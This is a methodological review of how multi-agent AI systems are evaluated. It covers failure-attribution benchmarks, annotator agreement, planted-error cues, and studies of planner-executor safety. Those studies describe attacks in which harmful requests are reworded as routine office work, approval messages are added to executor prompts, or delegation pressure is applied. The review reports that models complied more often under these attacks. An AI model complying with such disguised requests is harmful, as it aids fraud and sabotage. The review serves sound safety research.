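The headline figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, are averages over both kinds of system and over runs with and without the correct answer. Each figure comes from the method that did best on that task, which was reading the whole trace for agents and reading step by step for steps.

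On the Magentic-One runs, the step percentages represent two to five correct answers per method. The best result, 8.8% when the model was not given the task's correct answer, is five out of 57 (Wilson interval about 4% to 19%). GPT-4o was clearly poor at finding the labelled step in these long traces, but there were too few successes to rank the three methods.

Attributing failures is difficult partly because Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of its 184 failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems and includes the prompts and messages each agent saw. A GPT-4o judge that could look up individual steps identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of these runs and the responsible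 agent in 66%. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, its accuracy fell to 17% for steps and 54% for agents.

### Agreement beyond chance

An answer key is weak if another careful expert would have written a different one. To check this, researchers have two people label the same runs separately and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who both blame the payments agent most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, is

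$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. In an invented example, annotators A and B label 50 failed runs of the refund desk.

| | B blames payments | B blames intake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blames payments | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| A blames intake | 4 | 6 | 10 |
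| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The two annotators agree on 42 of the 50 runs, so $p_o$ is 0.84. Each blames the payments agent in 80% of runs, so $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. The two human audits of the airline tasks agreed slightly less often but had a higher kappa, because chance accounted for less of their agreement. The refund labels are weakest for the intake agent, which at least one annotator blamed in 14 runs but both blamed in only six.

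Kappa measures reliability, so two annotators with the same misconception about the refund policy would have a high kappa and wrong labels. The same calculation works for two LLM judges, whose agreement matters in the next section's safety study.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more annotators and to incomplete sets of labels. Chen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, based on the first round of labelling, before their three annotators talked to each other. Alpha can only be calculated from runs that at least two people labelled. Chen and colleagues write that the annotators divided the runs evenly, and the paper does not give the number of runs that more than one of them labelled. For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues report disagreement only for the labels that an expert had marked as uncertain.

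Chen and colleagues followed much the same consensus procedure as Zhang and colleagues. Their annotators reviewed uncertain runs together, settled them by mutual agreement instead of a majority vote, and then checked samples of each other's labels. The final labels are unanimous. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a web page one annotator forgot to open, but it can also end with the least confident person giving way, so unanimity is poor evidence that a fourth expert would agree.

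### Is there one responsible step?

Who&When and TraceElephant can assign blame differently for the same run. In TraceElephant, the responsible step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable, and if an agent whose job is to check the work misses a mistake it could have caught, the blame moves to that agent. Suppose the intake agent reports that a customer bought her kettle 64 days ago instead of 34, and the payments agent, whose role includes checking the date, declines the refund without looking it up. The intake agent is responsible under Who&When's definition, because correcting its message would have saved the refund, but the payments agent is responsible under TraceElephant's, because it could have caught the error. A judge that understood the run perfectly could therefore still be marked wrong on one of the benchmarks.

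In some runs, no single correction would have made the task succeed. Chen and colleagues tested suspected steps by correcting the error and replaying the run, but they checked only the next three steps, not whether the task succeeded. They explain that many failures come from the system's design, so a local correction may not make the whole run succeed. Such a run has no decisive error under the definition in Who&When, but the Who&When annotators still had to name one.

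In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) let their annotators disagree. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from teams assembled by CaptainAgent. Kim and colleagues hired three experts through a freelancing site after technical interviews and trial annotations. Each expert worked alone through every step of every run, marked the steps that contributed to the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 expert-hours.

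Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames a different step from an analyst who would also accept starting with code. Both positions are reasonable, and more discussion might not reveal a fact that decides between them.

These figures do not show how often the experts would have disagreed about the main cause, because each expert could mark any number of steps. A strict expert would mark many steps that the others did not, even if they all agreed on the worst mistake.

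MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores a judge from 0 to 1 on how well its own ranking matches. On the Magentic-One runs, a random ranking scored 0.13 on the main version of this measure. Five of the six models scored between 0.37 and 0.44, and the smallest, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.29. In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from assuming a single correct step and that the models are capable enough. Their evidence supports giving partial credit for reasonable answers, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement, because they also used newer models, combined three answers from each, and changed the measure.

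Another option is to label the kind of failure but not the step where it happened. MAST (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises its broad sources of failure as system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification. According to In and colleagues, MAST comes with about 1,600 traces, which experts and automated methods labelled together. Each label applies to a whole run, so the labels could show a developer that the refund desk rarely verifies anything, but not which message to look at first.

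Pitre and colleagues built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates between language models, and they allow several labels per debate. They also found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but a wrong framing that persisted despite correction appeared in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Because successful runs also contain mistakes, finding a mistake in a failed run does not by itself explain the failure.

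Language models did most of this labelling, but three people also annotated 200 of the failures. Their choices of broad category overlapped by 0.82, measured as the number of labels that the annotators shared divided by the number that any of them used. This figure is not corrected for chance. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, so annotators who always chose that category would overlap a good deal even if they had not read the debates.

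### Planted errors and the cues they leave

Hand labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so newer benchmarks plant errors in the runs. Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, adds an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to make it commit an error, labels that step as the error, and lets the run continue. This method produced 6,257 text traces, 34 times the 184 in Who&When.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether a judge needs to understand such traces to score well. They audited three benchmarks, Who&When Pro, AFTraj and Aegis, but not Who&When, whose failures arose without planted errors. Finding a planted error should require comparing steps. For example, an agent announces that it is ready to put a book on the sofa, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book. Xu and Gao looked for cues, which are features that give away the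 labelled step without the need for comparison, and proposed four tests.

Input restriction means giving a simple program only part of the trace. Xu and Gao trained a word-frequency classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step, then picks the highest-scoring step. They tested it on tasks held out from training, in the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agents' reasoning. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game set in a household, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1, with the full trace but no training on the labels, found 58.8% of the errors in ALFAgent.

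Some planted errors in ALFAgent begin with a set phrase such as "Repetitive loop", but the classifier still found 98.4% of the planted errors after Xu and Gao deleted the recurring phrases and retrained it. The retrained classifier relied on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". These words might be traces of the planted instruction, or the faulty steps might state their mistakes so plainly that a careful reader could spot them without seeing the other steps. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a perfect score on these runs does not require comparing steps.

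A second cue in ALFAgent is that the resumed run records no reasoning after the planted error. A rule that ignores the text and picks the last step with recorded reasoning finds the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs.

A cue-following test checks whether judges use a cue that is known to exist. Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for every step after the error, which extended the reasoning to the end of the run without moving the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Neither model changed a correct answer to the new last step.

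Judges trained on the benchmark's labels behaved very differently. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, twice each. All four versions scored 99.7–100% on unseen tasks, 41 points above GPT-4.1. With the added reasoning, the two versions of the larger model lost 31 and 36 points, and those of the smaller model lost 98 and 99. The larger model had lost only 4.5 points to the same text before fine-tuning, so the text itself was not especially confusing. A developer who chose a judge by its benchmark score would have picked one that often blamed the wrong step when a system recorded its reasoning to the end.

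Few of the lost answers moved to the new last step, and most moved to other steps after the error. The fine-tuned models evidently depended on where the reasoning stopped, but they did not simply pick the last step that contained reasoning. Xu and Gao also measure the loss of accuracy, because counting only answers at the new last step would have missed the problem.

### When the mix of failures decides the ranking

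Residual accuracy is a judge's accuracy on the runs that a cue-only program gets wrong. It is useless for ALFAgent, where the word classifier makes no errors, but informative for AFTraj. AFTraj's official test set has 163 failures: 108 injected and 55 natural, meaning the agents made the errors unprompted. The judge reads each trace turn by turn and must identify the faulty turn when it first raises an alarm.

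A word classifier that uses only the current turn was right on 82 of the 163 failures. GPT-4.1 was also right on 82, but both were right on only 36. Each found 46 errors that the other missed, so GPT-4.1's residual accuracy, measured on the 81 errors that the classifier missed, was 57%.

The fourth test, aggregation, recalculates the scores with different weights or a different measure. The table separates the two kinds of failure in AFTraj, and its last column, calculated from the published results, weights them equally. "Probe" is a classifier trained on the internal states of a small language model as it reads the trace.

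| Method | Injected (108) | Natural (55) | Official mix | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| Probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% | 59.2% |

The word classifier ties with GPT-4.1 only at the official mix of failures, just as the refund desk's 50% depended on the share of disputes. Probe leads DeepSeek V4 Pro when injected errors make up more than 63.0% of the failures, and the official share is 66.3%. That crossover point is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 38% to 92%.

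Subject matter could explain part of the difference, because every coding failure in the test set is injected, while most failures in agentic tasks, where agents act in an environment, are natural. Among the 68 agentic failures, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors fell from 46 points to 12.5, and the interval included zero. Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 agentic failures from the wider AFTraj collection. On injected errors, a classifier that read the words of a turn scored 64%, compared with 45% for one that saw only the turn's position, length and format. On natural errors, reading the words gave no advantage (58% against 63%). Injected errors thus seem to have recognisable wording even within a single kind of task.

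In Aegis, the choice of measure matters more than the mix. A judge must name all the faulty agents in a conversation. The usual score, micro-F1, combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of faulty agents found. Like τ-bench's empty agent, a program that accuses every agent is of little practical use, yet it scored 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct sets of agents, the program fell to 1.5% and GPT-4.1 to 20.7%.

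### Injected errors against natural ones

Injecting errors gives researchers labels that do not depend on anyone's reading of the trace. They can produce thousands of examples, including rare kinds of error, and check whether a judge locates each injected error. But the label records where they intervened, and another step may also deserve blame. Xu and Gao acknowledge that they mark a judge wrong if it names a different but equally valid step.

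Injected errors are also less realistic. An agent told to make a mistake may word it differently from one that is merely confused, and the word classifiers relied on a difference of this kind. The designers decide how often each error appears. Injection also gives the failure in every run a single clear starting point, which many natural failures lack, as the disagreements in MP-Bench suggest.

Claims about debugging real systems depend mainly on natural failures, which are scarce. GPT-4.1 scored 54.5% on AFTraj (30 correct out of 55), with a Wilson interval of about 42% to 67%.

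Natural failures can contain cues as well. In the Magentic-One runs of Who&When, the web-browsing agent was responsible more often than any other. The most frequently responsible of five agents must account for at least 20% of the failures, so a judge that always blamed the browsing agent would be right at least that often, compared with 12% for a random guess. Chen and colleagues also found that the responsible steps in Magentic-One runs cluster near the start. Fixed guesses such as "always the browser" or "always the second step" are easy to score and are a stricter baseline than random guessing.

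## Thirty planner-executor scenarios and their external validation

When two agents carry out a harmful request that a single model would have refused, the cause could be the extra agent, the wording of the request, or something one agent told the other. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with 30 hand-written scenarios. They then repeated the experiment on 84 scenarios adapted from four public benchmarks, where one finding held up but another mostly didn't.

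### Five routes to the executor

The system consists of two language models, a planner that turns a task into steps and an executor that carries them out. The attacker controls only the task description. The agents have no tools, so the experiment measures whether the executor complies with harmful requests, not whether it could do damage. It counts as complying if it performs the harmful action in its reply or gives detailed instructions for it.

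The scenarios cover data theft, unauthorised access, misuse of computing power, privacy violations, fraud and sabotage, with four to six of each. Every scenario has an explicit version, which states the harmful aim, and a reworded version, which presents it as routine office work. In one fraud scenario, the reworded version describes a payment to a criminal as paying a supplier's invoice. Five benign control tasks, such as summarising or translating a text, test whether a model refuses everything.

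Each scenario reaches the executor by five routes. In two of these routes, the executor's standing instructions include an approval message stating that the planner has already checked and approved the task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each executor complied.

| Condition | Request | Planner | Approval message | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
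|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit | No | No | 43.3 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 35.6 |
| 2 | Reworded | No | No | 64.4 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| 3 | Reworded | Yes | No | 41.1 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 41.1 |
| 4 | Explicit | Yes | Yes | 31.1 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| 5 | Reworded | Yes | Yes | 43.3 | 8.9 | 38.9 | 56.7 |

GPT-4o-mini was the planner when Claude was the executor, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner for the other three executors. Liu and colleagues ran every scenario three times per condition, so each percentage comes from 90 runs. GPT-4o-mini was also the LLM judge and labelled each reply as compliant, refused or ambiguous. The main rates count ambiguous replies as not compliant.

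### Three contrasts and a total

Let $R_1$ to $R_5$ be the compliance rates in the five conditions. The three contrasts are

$$F_1=R_2-R_1,\qquad F_2=R_3-R_2,\qquad F_3=R_5-R_3$$

$F_1$ is the effect of rewording the request, $F_2$ is the effect of sending the reworded request through the planner, and $F_3$ is the effect of adding the approval message. They sum to $R_5-R_1$, the total change from an explicit request made directly to a reworded request that goes through the whole pipeline. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the true average change were zero.

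| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | +21 (0.012) | +8 (0.33) | +14 (0.045) | +14 (0.045) |
| Planner | −23 (0.022) | 0 (1.00) | +4 (0.50) | −9 (0.103) |
| Approval message | +2 (0.72) | −17 (0.011) | +11 (0.039) | +16 (0.050) |
| Total | 0 (1.00) | −9 (0.20) | +30 (0.001) | +21 (0.026) |

Rewording raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance by 21 points and the planner lowered it by 23, so the total change makes the model appear unaffected by the pipeline. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the safest of the four models when asked directly but had the largest total increase in compliance.

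The total is still a poor measure of the second agent's effect, because it also includes the effect of the attacker's rewording. Condition 4, which none of the three contrasts uses, allows a cleaner comparison. When the request was explicit, the pipeline raised Gemini's compliance by 29 points, from 8.9% to 37.8%, and rewording then added only one more point. Rewording had added 14 points when Gemini received the request directly, so the size of each contrast depends on the order of the changes. For both explicit and reworded requests, the pipeline lowered compliance for GPT-4o-mini and Claude and raised it for Gemini and DeepSeek.

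### Scenario means

Liu and colleagues average the three runs of each scenario before testing anything, because repeated runs are not new cases. For each contrast, this gives 30 differences $d_i$, one per scenario. The paired t-test compares their mean with its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{30}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the 30 differences. Every scenario appears in both conditions, so scenarios that all models refuse or all models accept add little noise.

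Even with pairing, 30 scenarios leave a lot of uncertainty. The p-value for Gemini's total implies a standard error of about 8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly +13 to +47.

### Correction for multiple testing

Three contrasts for each of four models make 12 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Researchers who run many tests therefore need a threshold stricter than 0.05 for each test.

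Liu and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers declare significant. To apply it, they sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\times 0.05$$

The result with the largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all those with smaller p-values. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value, 0.011, would have to be at most 0.0042. The second, 0.012, would need to be at most 0.0083, and the third, 0.022, at most 0.0125. None of the 12 meets its threshold.

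The four totals form a separate family of tests with less strict thresholds. Gemini's p-value of 0.001 is well below the required 0.0125. DeepSeek's 0.026 is just above its threshold of 0.025, so its increase of 21 points is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The effects may be real even though they fail the correction. Six of the 12 p-values are below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, and seven results would pass at a false discovery rate of 10%. The 30 scenarios give good reason to run a larger study, but they do not establish any particular contrast. The contrasts are also linked, since GPT-4o-mini's +21 and −23 both depend on the 64.4% in condition 2. If that rate was high by chance, both effects are exaggerated.

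### How the planner lowered compliance

Liu and colleagues conclude that the planner protected GPT-4o-mini mainly by refusing. In a follow-up with explicit requests, the executor complied in 6.3% of cases when the Claude planner refused and in 78.6% when it produced steps. The 78.6% rate is higher than the 64.4% for reworded requests without a planner, and they take this as a sign that a plan can make the executor more compliant.

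The follow-up has only 30 cases, and the percentages correspond to 1 of 16 and 11 of 14. The Wilson interval for 11 of 14 is about 52% to 92%, which includes 64.4%. The planner probably also refused the most blatant requests, leaving requests the executor was more likely to accept anyway.

Refusal also explains less of the 23-point reduction than the paper suggests, because that reduction was measured on reworded requests. The Claude planner refused 46.7% of explicit requests but only 8.9% of reworded ones. Refusals could therefore account for at most about 9 of the 23 points, assuming GPT-4o-mini would have complied with every reworded request that Claude refused. Most of the reduction must come from something else, such as warnings in the plans, steps that left out the harmful part, or partial refusals that the classifier missed.

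The choice of planner also matters a lot. When Gemini planned for itself, its total increase was 66 points instead of 30, and DeepSeek's was 41 instead of 21. Liu and colleagues tested only some of the 16 possible pairings, so they cannot fully separate the planner's influence from the executor's.

### Eighty-four borrowed scenarios

Authors who write their own cases may unintentionally favor their hypothesis. For instance, the reworded requests could have been unusually persuasive. To check this, Liu and colleagues took 84 attack scenarios and 24 benign controls from four public agent-safety benchmarks (AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent-SafetyBench). They wrote each attack in an explicit and a reworded version and ran the same five conditions. The last two rows of the table show the total effect minus the rewording effect, which is the effect of the pipeline on a reworded request.

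| Change in percentage points | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, original 30 | +21 | +8 | +14 | +14 |
| Rewording, external 84 | +11 | −3 | +13 | +23 |
| Total, original 30 | 0 | −9 | +30 | +21 |
| Total, external 84 | +2 | −4 | +10 | −6 |
| Pipeline only, original 30 | −21 | −17 | +16 | +7 |
| Pipeline only, external 84 | −9 | −1 | −3 | −29 |

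The rewording effect persisted for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, with p-values of 0.009 or less. Liu and colleagues also reran all 114 attack scenarios and pooled the results. The pooled effect was +16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and +24 points for DeepSeek, and all three effects remained significant after correction. For Claude, the pooled effect was +0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to +6.

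Pooling makes the estimates more precise but mixes the original cases with those meant to check them. In the new run, the original 30 scenarios gave larger effects than before, +30 for GPT-4o-mini and +24 for Gemini, which raised the pooled figures. The external scenarios alone are the better test, and they gave +11 for GPT-4o-mini and +13 for Gemini.

These results support the claim that three small models comply more often in a text-only test when an attacker presents a harmful request as routine work, and that the effect is not limited to scenarios Liu and colleagues invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception, since its interval excludes effects as large as the other three estimates. But both conditions in this comparison send the request directly to a single model, so the effect that persisted concerns wording and doesn't require a second agent. The experiment also doesn't measure how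 often a planner would disguise a harmful request on its own, because Liu and colleagues wrote the reworded versions.

The total pipeline effect was much less stable. Gemini's fell from +30 to +10, and DeepSeek's fell from +21 to −6, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.26). Chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's change, because the two estimates differ by 27 points, about 2.6 times the standard error that their p-values imply. The scenarios themselves probably matter.

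Gemini's remaining +10 is not evidence that the pipeline is dangerous either, because rewording alone accounts for +13, so the planner and approval message together slightly reduced compliance. On the external scenarios, the pipeline did not increase compliance with reworded requests for any of the four models. The results for these planner-executor pairs therefore do not support a general claim that adding a planner makes a system less safe.

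### What the borrowed cases lost

Liu and colleagues took the external scenarios from other researchers but rewrote them for their own procedure. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) describes AgentHarm as having 104 synthetic tools, with a harmful task typically requiring two to eight of them. An agent can fail such a task because it refuses or because it is not capable enough, whereas the adapted version requires only a text reply.

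The change is larger for AgentDojo. *SafeEvolve* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's agents start with a legitimate goal and encounter the attack in information returned by a tool. A safe agent ignores the injected instruction and finishes the user's task. In the adapted version, the harmful instruction is the task. The adapted cases therefore no longer test the ability that the original benchmark measures, because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at noticing instructions injected into a web page.

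Scores on the original benchmarks may also disagree. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a fourth benchmark about breaking rules to meet targets. They found no evidence that the four rankings agreed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm but failed every AgentDojo attack. Li and colleagues argue that these failures are genuine because the pattern recurs across AgentDojo's settings. But accidentally reversed scores would produce the same pattern, so the AgentDojo result needs an independent check. If the disagreement is real, averaging scenarios from several benchmarks could hide opposite effects, and reporting results separately for each source benchmark would be more informative.

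Rewording the requests may also have changed their meaning. A request to pay a supplier's invoice is harmful only if something shows that the invoice is false. If the rewording removes every such sign, the executor is right to comply, and a higher compliance rate doesn't indicate lower safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the 84 external pairs and judged 74 equivalent, 8 partly equivalent and 2 not equivalent. Liu and colleagues then revised the set. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was also a planner and an executor in the experiment, and it could miss the same problems as the other models. No human reviewer unaware of the hypothesis has checked the pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not screen the original 30.

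A stronger design would pair each reworded request with a similar legitimate one, such as a real invoice with matching records. A safe executor would pay the real invoice and refuse the reworded request. If a careful person could not tell the two apart, the scenario would not be a fair test.

### The judge's share of the result

Safety rates also depend on which model judges compliance. Liu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rescore 898 replies. Agreement between pairs of judges, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.36 to 0.56. For GPT-4o-mini's replies, the compliance rate was 48% with GPT-4o-mini itself as judge, 20% with Claude and 26% with Gemini.

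A judge that is too strict or too lenient in every condition is less harmful to a contrast than one whose errors vary with the wording. Suppose a judge recognises a share $s$ of truly compliant replies and wrongly labels a share $f$ of the others as compliant. If the true compliance rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$\hat p=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $(s-f)$, so errors only shrink it. But if $f$ differs between conditions, errors can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose true compliance is 20% in both conditions, $s$ is 0.95, and $f$ is 0.05 for explicit requests and 0.20 for reworded ones. The measured rates are then 23% and 35%, a difference of 12 points.

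A manual check of 20 of GPT-4o-mini's replies to external scenarios gives some reason to suspect this kind of error. The judge had too readily labelled five of them compliant when they gave practical guidance without performing the action. A request that looks like routine work seems especially likely to produce such replies. Rescoring also changed the rewording effect for GPT-4o-mini on the original scenarios. The effect was +27 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge, +23 with Gemini and −3 with Claude, although these figures come from only one run per scenario. The DeepSeek result is more secure because it comes from three runs and was between +13 and +16 points with all three judges.

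Counting ambiguous replies as compliant barely changed the pooled effects of rewording, so those effects do not depend on how the judge treated ambiguous replies. This check does not address replies that the judge wrongly labeled compliant.

Other safety benchmarks have the same weakness. *MUSE* (2026) compared two judges on 190 conversational turns and found compliance rates of 12.1% with GPT-4o and 4.7% with GPT-5.2. Its developers chose GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-4o was also being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified labels to show that judges' false positives inflate reported attack success rates, and recommends correcting the rates for these errors.

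Even the same judge can give different results if researchers rephrase its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt with the same definition of harm. On the same replies from DeepSeek V3, these versions gave harmful-response rates from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this variation came from copyright cases, where the combined rate for all models varied by almost 40 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in the other six categories. Liu and colleagues have no copyright category, so their judge is probably less sensitive to wording than the 24-point range suggests. Zhang did not compare the versions with human labels, so the study does not show which is most accurate.

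### One sentence in the executor's prompt

The comparison for the approval message used a single wording. Liu and colleagues tested two alternatives on reworded requests that had gone through the planner. A neutral instruction to process the task raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance from 60% to 70% and lowered DeepSeek's from 60% to 47%. An instruction to evaluate the task independently lowered compliance from the same 60% to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for DeepSeek.

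Changing one sentence thus had a larger effect than any contrast in the main experiment. The approval contrast can show only how the executors respond to this particular message. To learn how they respond to delegation in general, researchers would need to sample many plausible messages, just as they sample scenarios. The 47-point drop is also uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini complied in 60% of cases at the start of this test but only 43% under the same condition in the main experiment.

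The sceptical instruction is easy for developers to add and worth trying. Its effect on legitimate work is unclear, because the reported benign results cover only the direct conditions and the standard pipeline. A low compliance rate could also mean that the executor has become suspicious of every invoice.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with prompt wording in *Delegated Misalignment*, which tested 49 harmful tasks. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 31% of the tasks alone and 78% when one copy delegated to another. However, the delegating agent's prompt also put it under pressure to finish the job, and without that pressure the rate was 47%. About two thirds of the apparent effect of delegation therefore depended on a few words that a developer could include or omit in any system.

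### An independent validation

*Clinical predictive models for recurrence and survival*, a review of prediction models for throat cancer, distinguishes validation within the study that developed a model from validation in a separate study with independent patients. The second set of scenarios is closer to validation within the original study. Its sources were new, but the same team selected and rewrote the cases, chose the judge and analysed the results.

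In medicine, *External validation of multivariable prediction models* found that only 31 of 78 validation studies compared or discussed the characteristics of the patients used to develop a model and those used to validate it. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell whether a result changed because the model was poor or because the patients were different. The two scenario sets used by Liu and colleagues clearly differ, since GPT-4o-mini complied with 43% of explicit requests in the original set and 13% in the external one. Counting the scenarios in each set by type of harm and severity could help explain why the pipeline effects changed.

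An independent team would ideally write or sample its own scenarios without knowing which of the original scenarios had produced large effects. It would fix the contrasts and the correction in advance, have people check the reworded requests, and use a judge model that was not itself tested. It would run the attacks with real tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and test every pairing of planner and executor.

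Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) provide part of this evidence in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, though they did not set out to replicate the 30 scenarios. They ran three existing benchmarks with working tools, changing the arrangement of agents but keeping the requests and scoring rules fixed. When GPT-4o planned the whole task and passed it to one executor, the share of harmful tasks completed fell from 10% to 5% in a web browser but rose from 9% to 23% in code generation. The direction of the effect depended on the setting here too, which makes it more credible that the pipeline effect is unstable.

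Newer models may also behave differently. The four executors are small and mostly older, and the only larger one Liu and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, so their percentages do not describe current frontier systems. Hagag and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks, however the agents were arranged. Ying and colleagues found higher rates on their tasks. GPT-5's rate of full compliance rose from 22% alone to 37% with delegation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 20% to 4%.

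An independent study would also need more scenarios to measure the total effect precisely. With 84 scenarios, the p-value for DeepSeek's −6-point effect implies a 95% interval from about −17 to +5 points. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many scenarios, or about 340.

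## Held-out partners in Melting Pot and the Concordia Contest

In the planner-executor tests, changing only the planner more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's total increase in compliance. More scenarios with the same planner would not have revealed this. An agent's result depends partly on the other agents present, so a negotiator may look skilful only because its usual partner gives way. To detect this, researchers need to hold out partners as well as situations. DeepMind designed Melting Pot, a suite of games, around held-out partners, and the Concordia Contest later applied the idea to language-model agents.

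### Familiar and new partners

In a hypothetical test, developers tune the refund desk's payments agent on a set of disputes, always pairing it with their own intake agent. They then measure its pass rate on 100 separate disputes in each of four combinations. The new intake agents come from other teams.

| | Familiar intake agent | New intake agents |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar disputes | 90% | 60% |
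| New disputes | 80% | 30% |

With the familiar intake agent, the pass rate falls by 10 points on new disputes, which suggests that the developers overfitted the payments agent to details of the familiar disputes that do not recur elsewhere. On familiar disputes, the pass rate falls by 30 points with new intake agents, which suggests overfitting to the partner. For example, the payments agent may rely on any defect appearing in the first line of the summary.

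When both change, the pass rate falls by 60 points, 20 more than the two separate drops combined. Perhaps the payments agent can fill in a missing detail in a dispute it knows but not in a new one. The 95% interval for these extra 20 points is about 4 to 36. With only 30 disputes per combination, the interval would include zero.

Scores can also drop without overfitting, because the new disputes may be harder or the new intake agents worse. An intake agent that forgets the order number would lower any payments agent's score. The developers therefore need a reference, such as a payments agent that another team built to work with those intake agents. If the reference agent passes 90% of the familiar disputes with them, the developers' agent scored 60% because it failed to adapt. If the reference agent also passes 60%, the intake agents are probably poor.

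Melting Pot tests agents with new partners in familiar situations, while most benchmarks with held-out cases keep the partners and change the situation. The Concordia Contest changes both at once.

### How Melting Pot works

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Each game has a substrate, which includes the map, objects and rules but not the players. In the substrate Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The agents under test are the focal population, and the background population consists of other agents, called bots. A substrate and a background population make up a test scenario. Developers may train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but never with the bots.

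The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to 16 players each. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and let players have different roles.

Held-out partners make it practical to create this many tests. Leibo and colleagues compare building a new test environment to designing a computer game, whereas adding new bots turns an existing game into a new test. To make a bot, a designer chooses a behaviour, trains agents with rewards for it, and, if necessary, joins several trained behaviours with simple code. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans the river only when others are cleaning. After making a bot, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes (complete plays of the game) to check that it behaves as intended.

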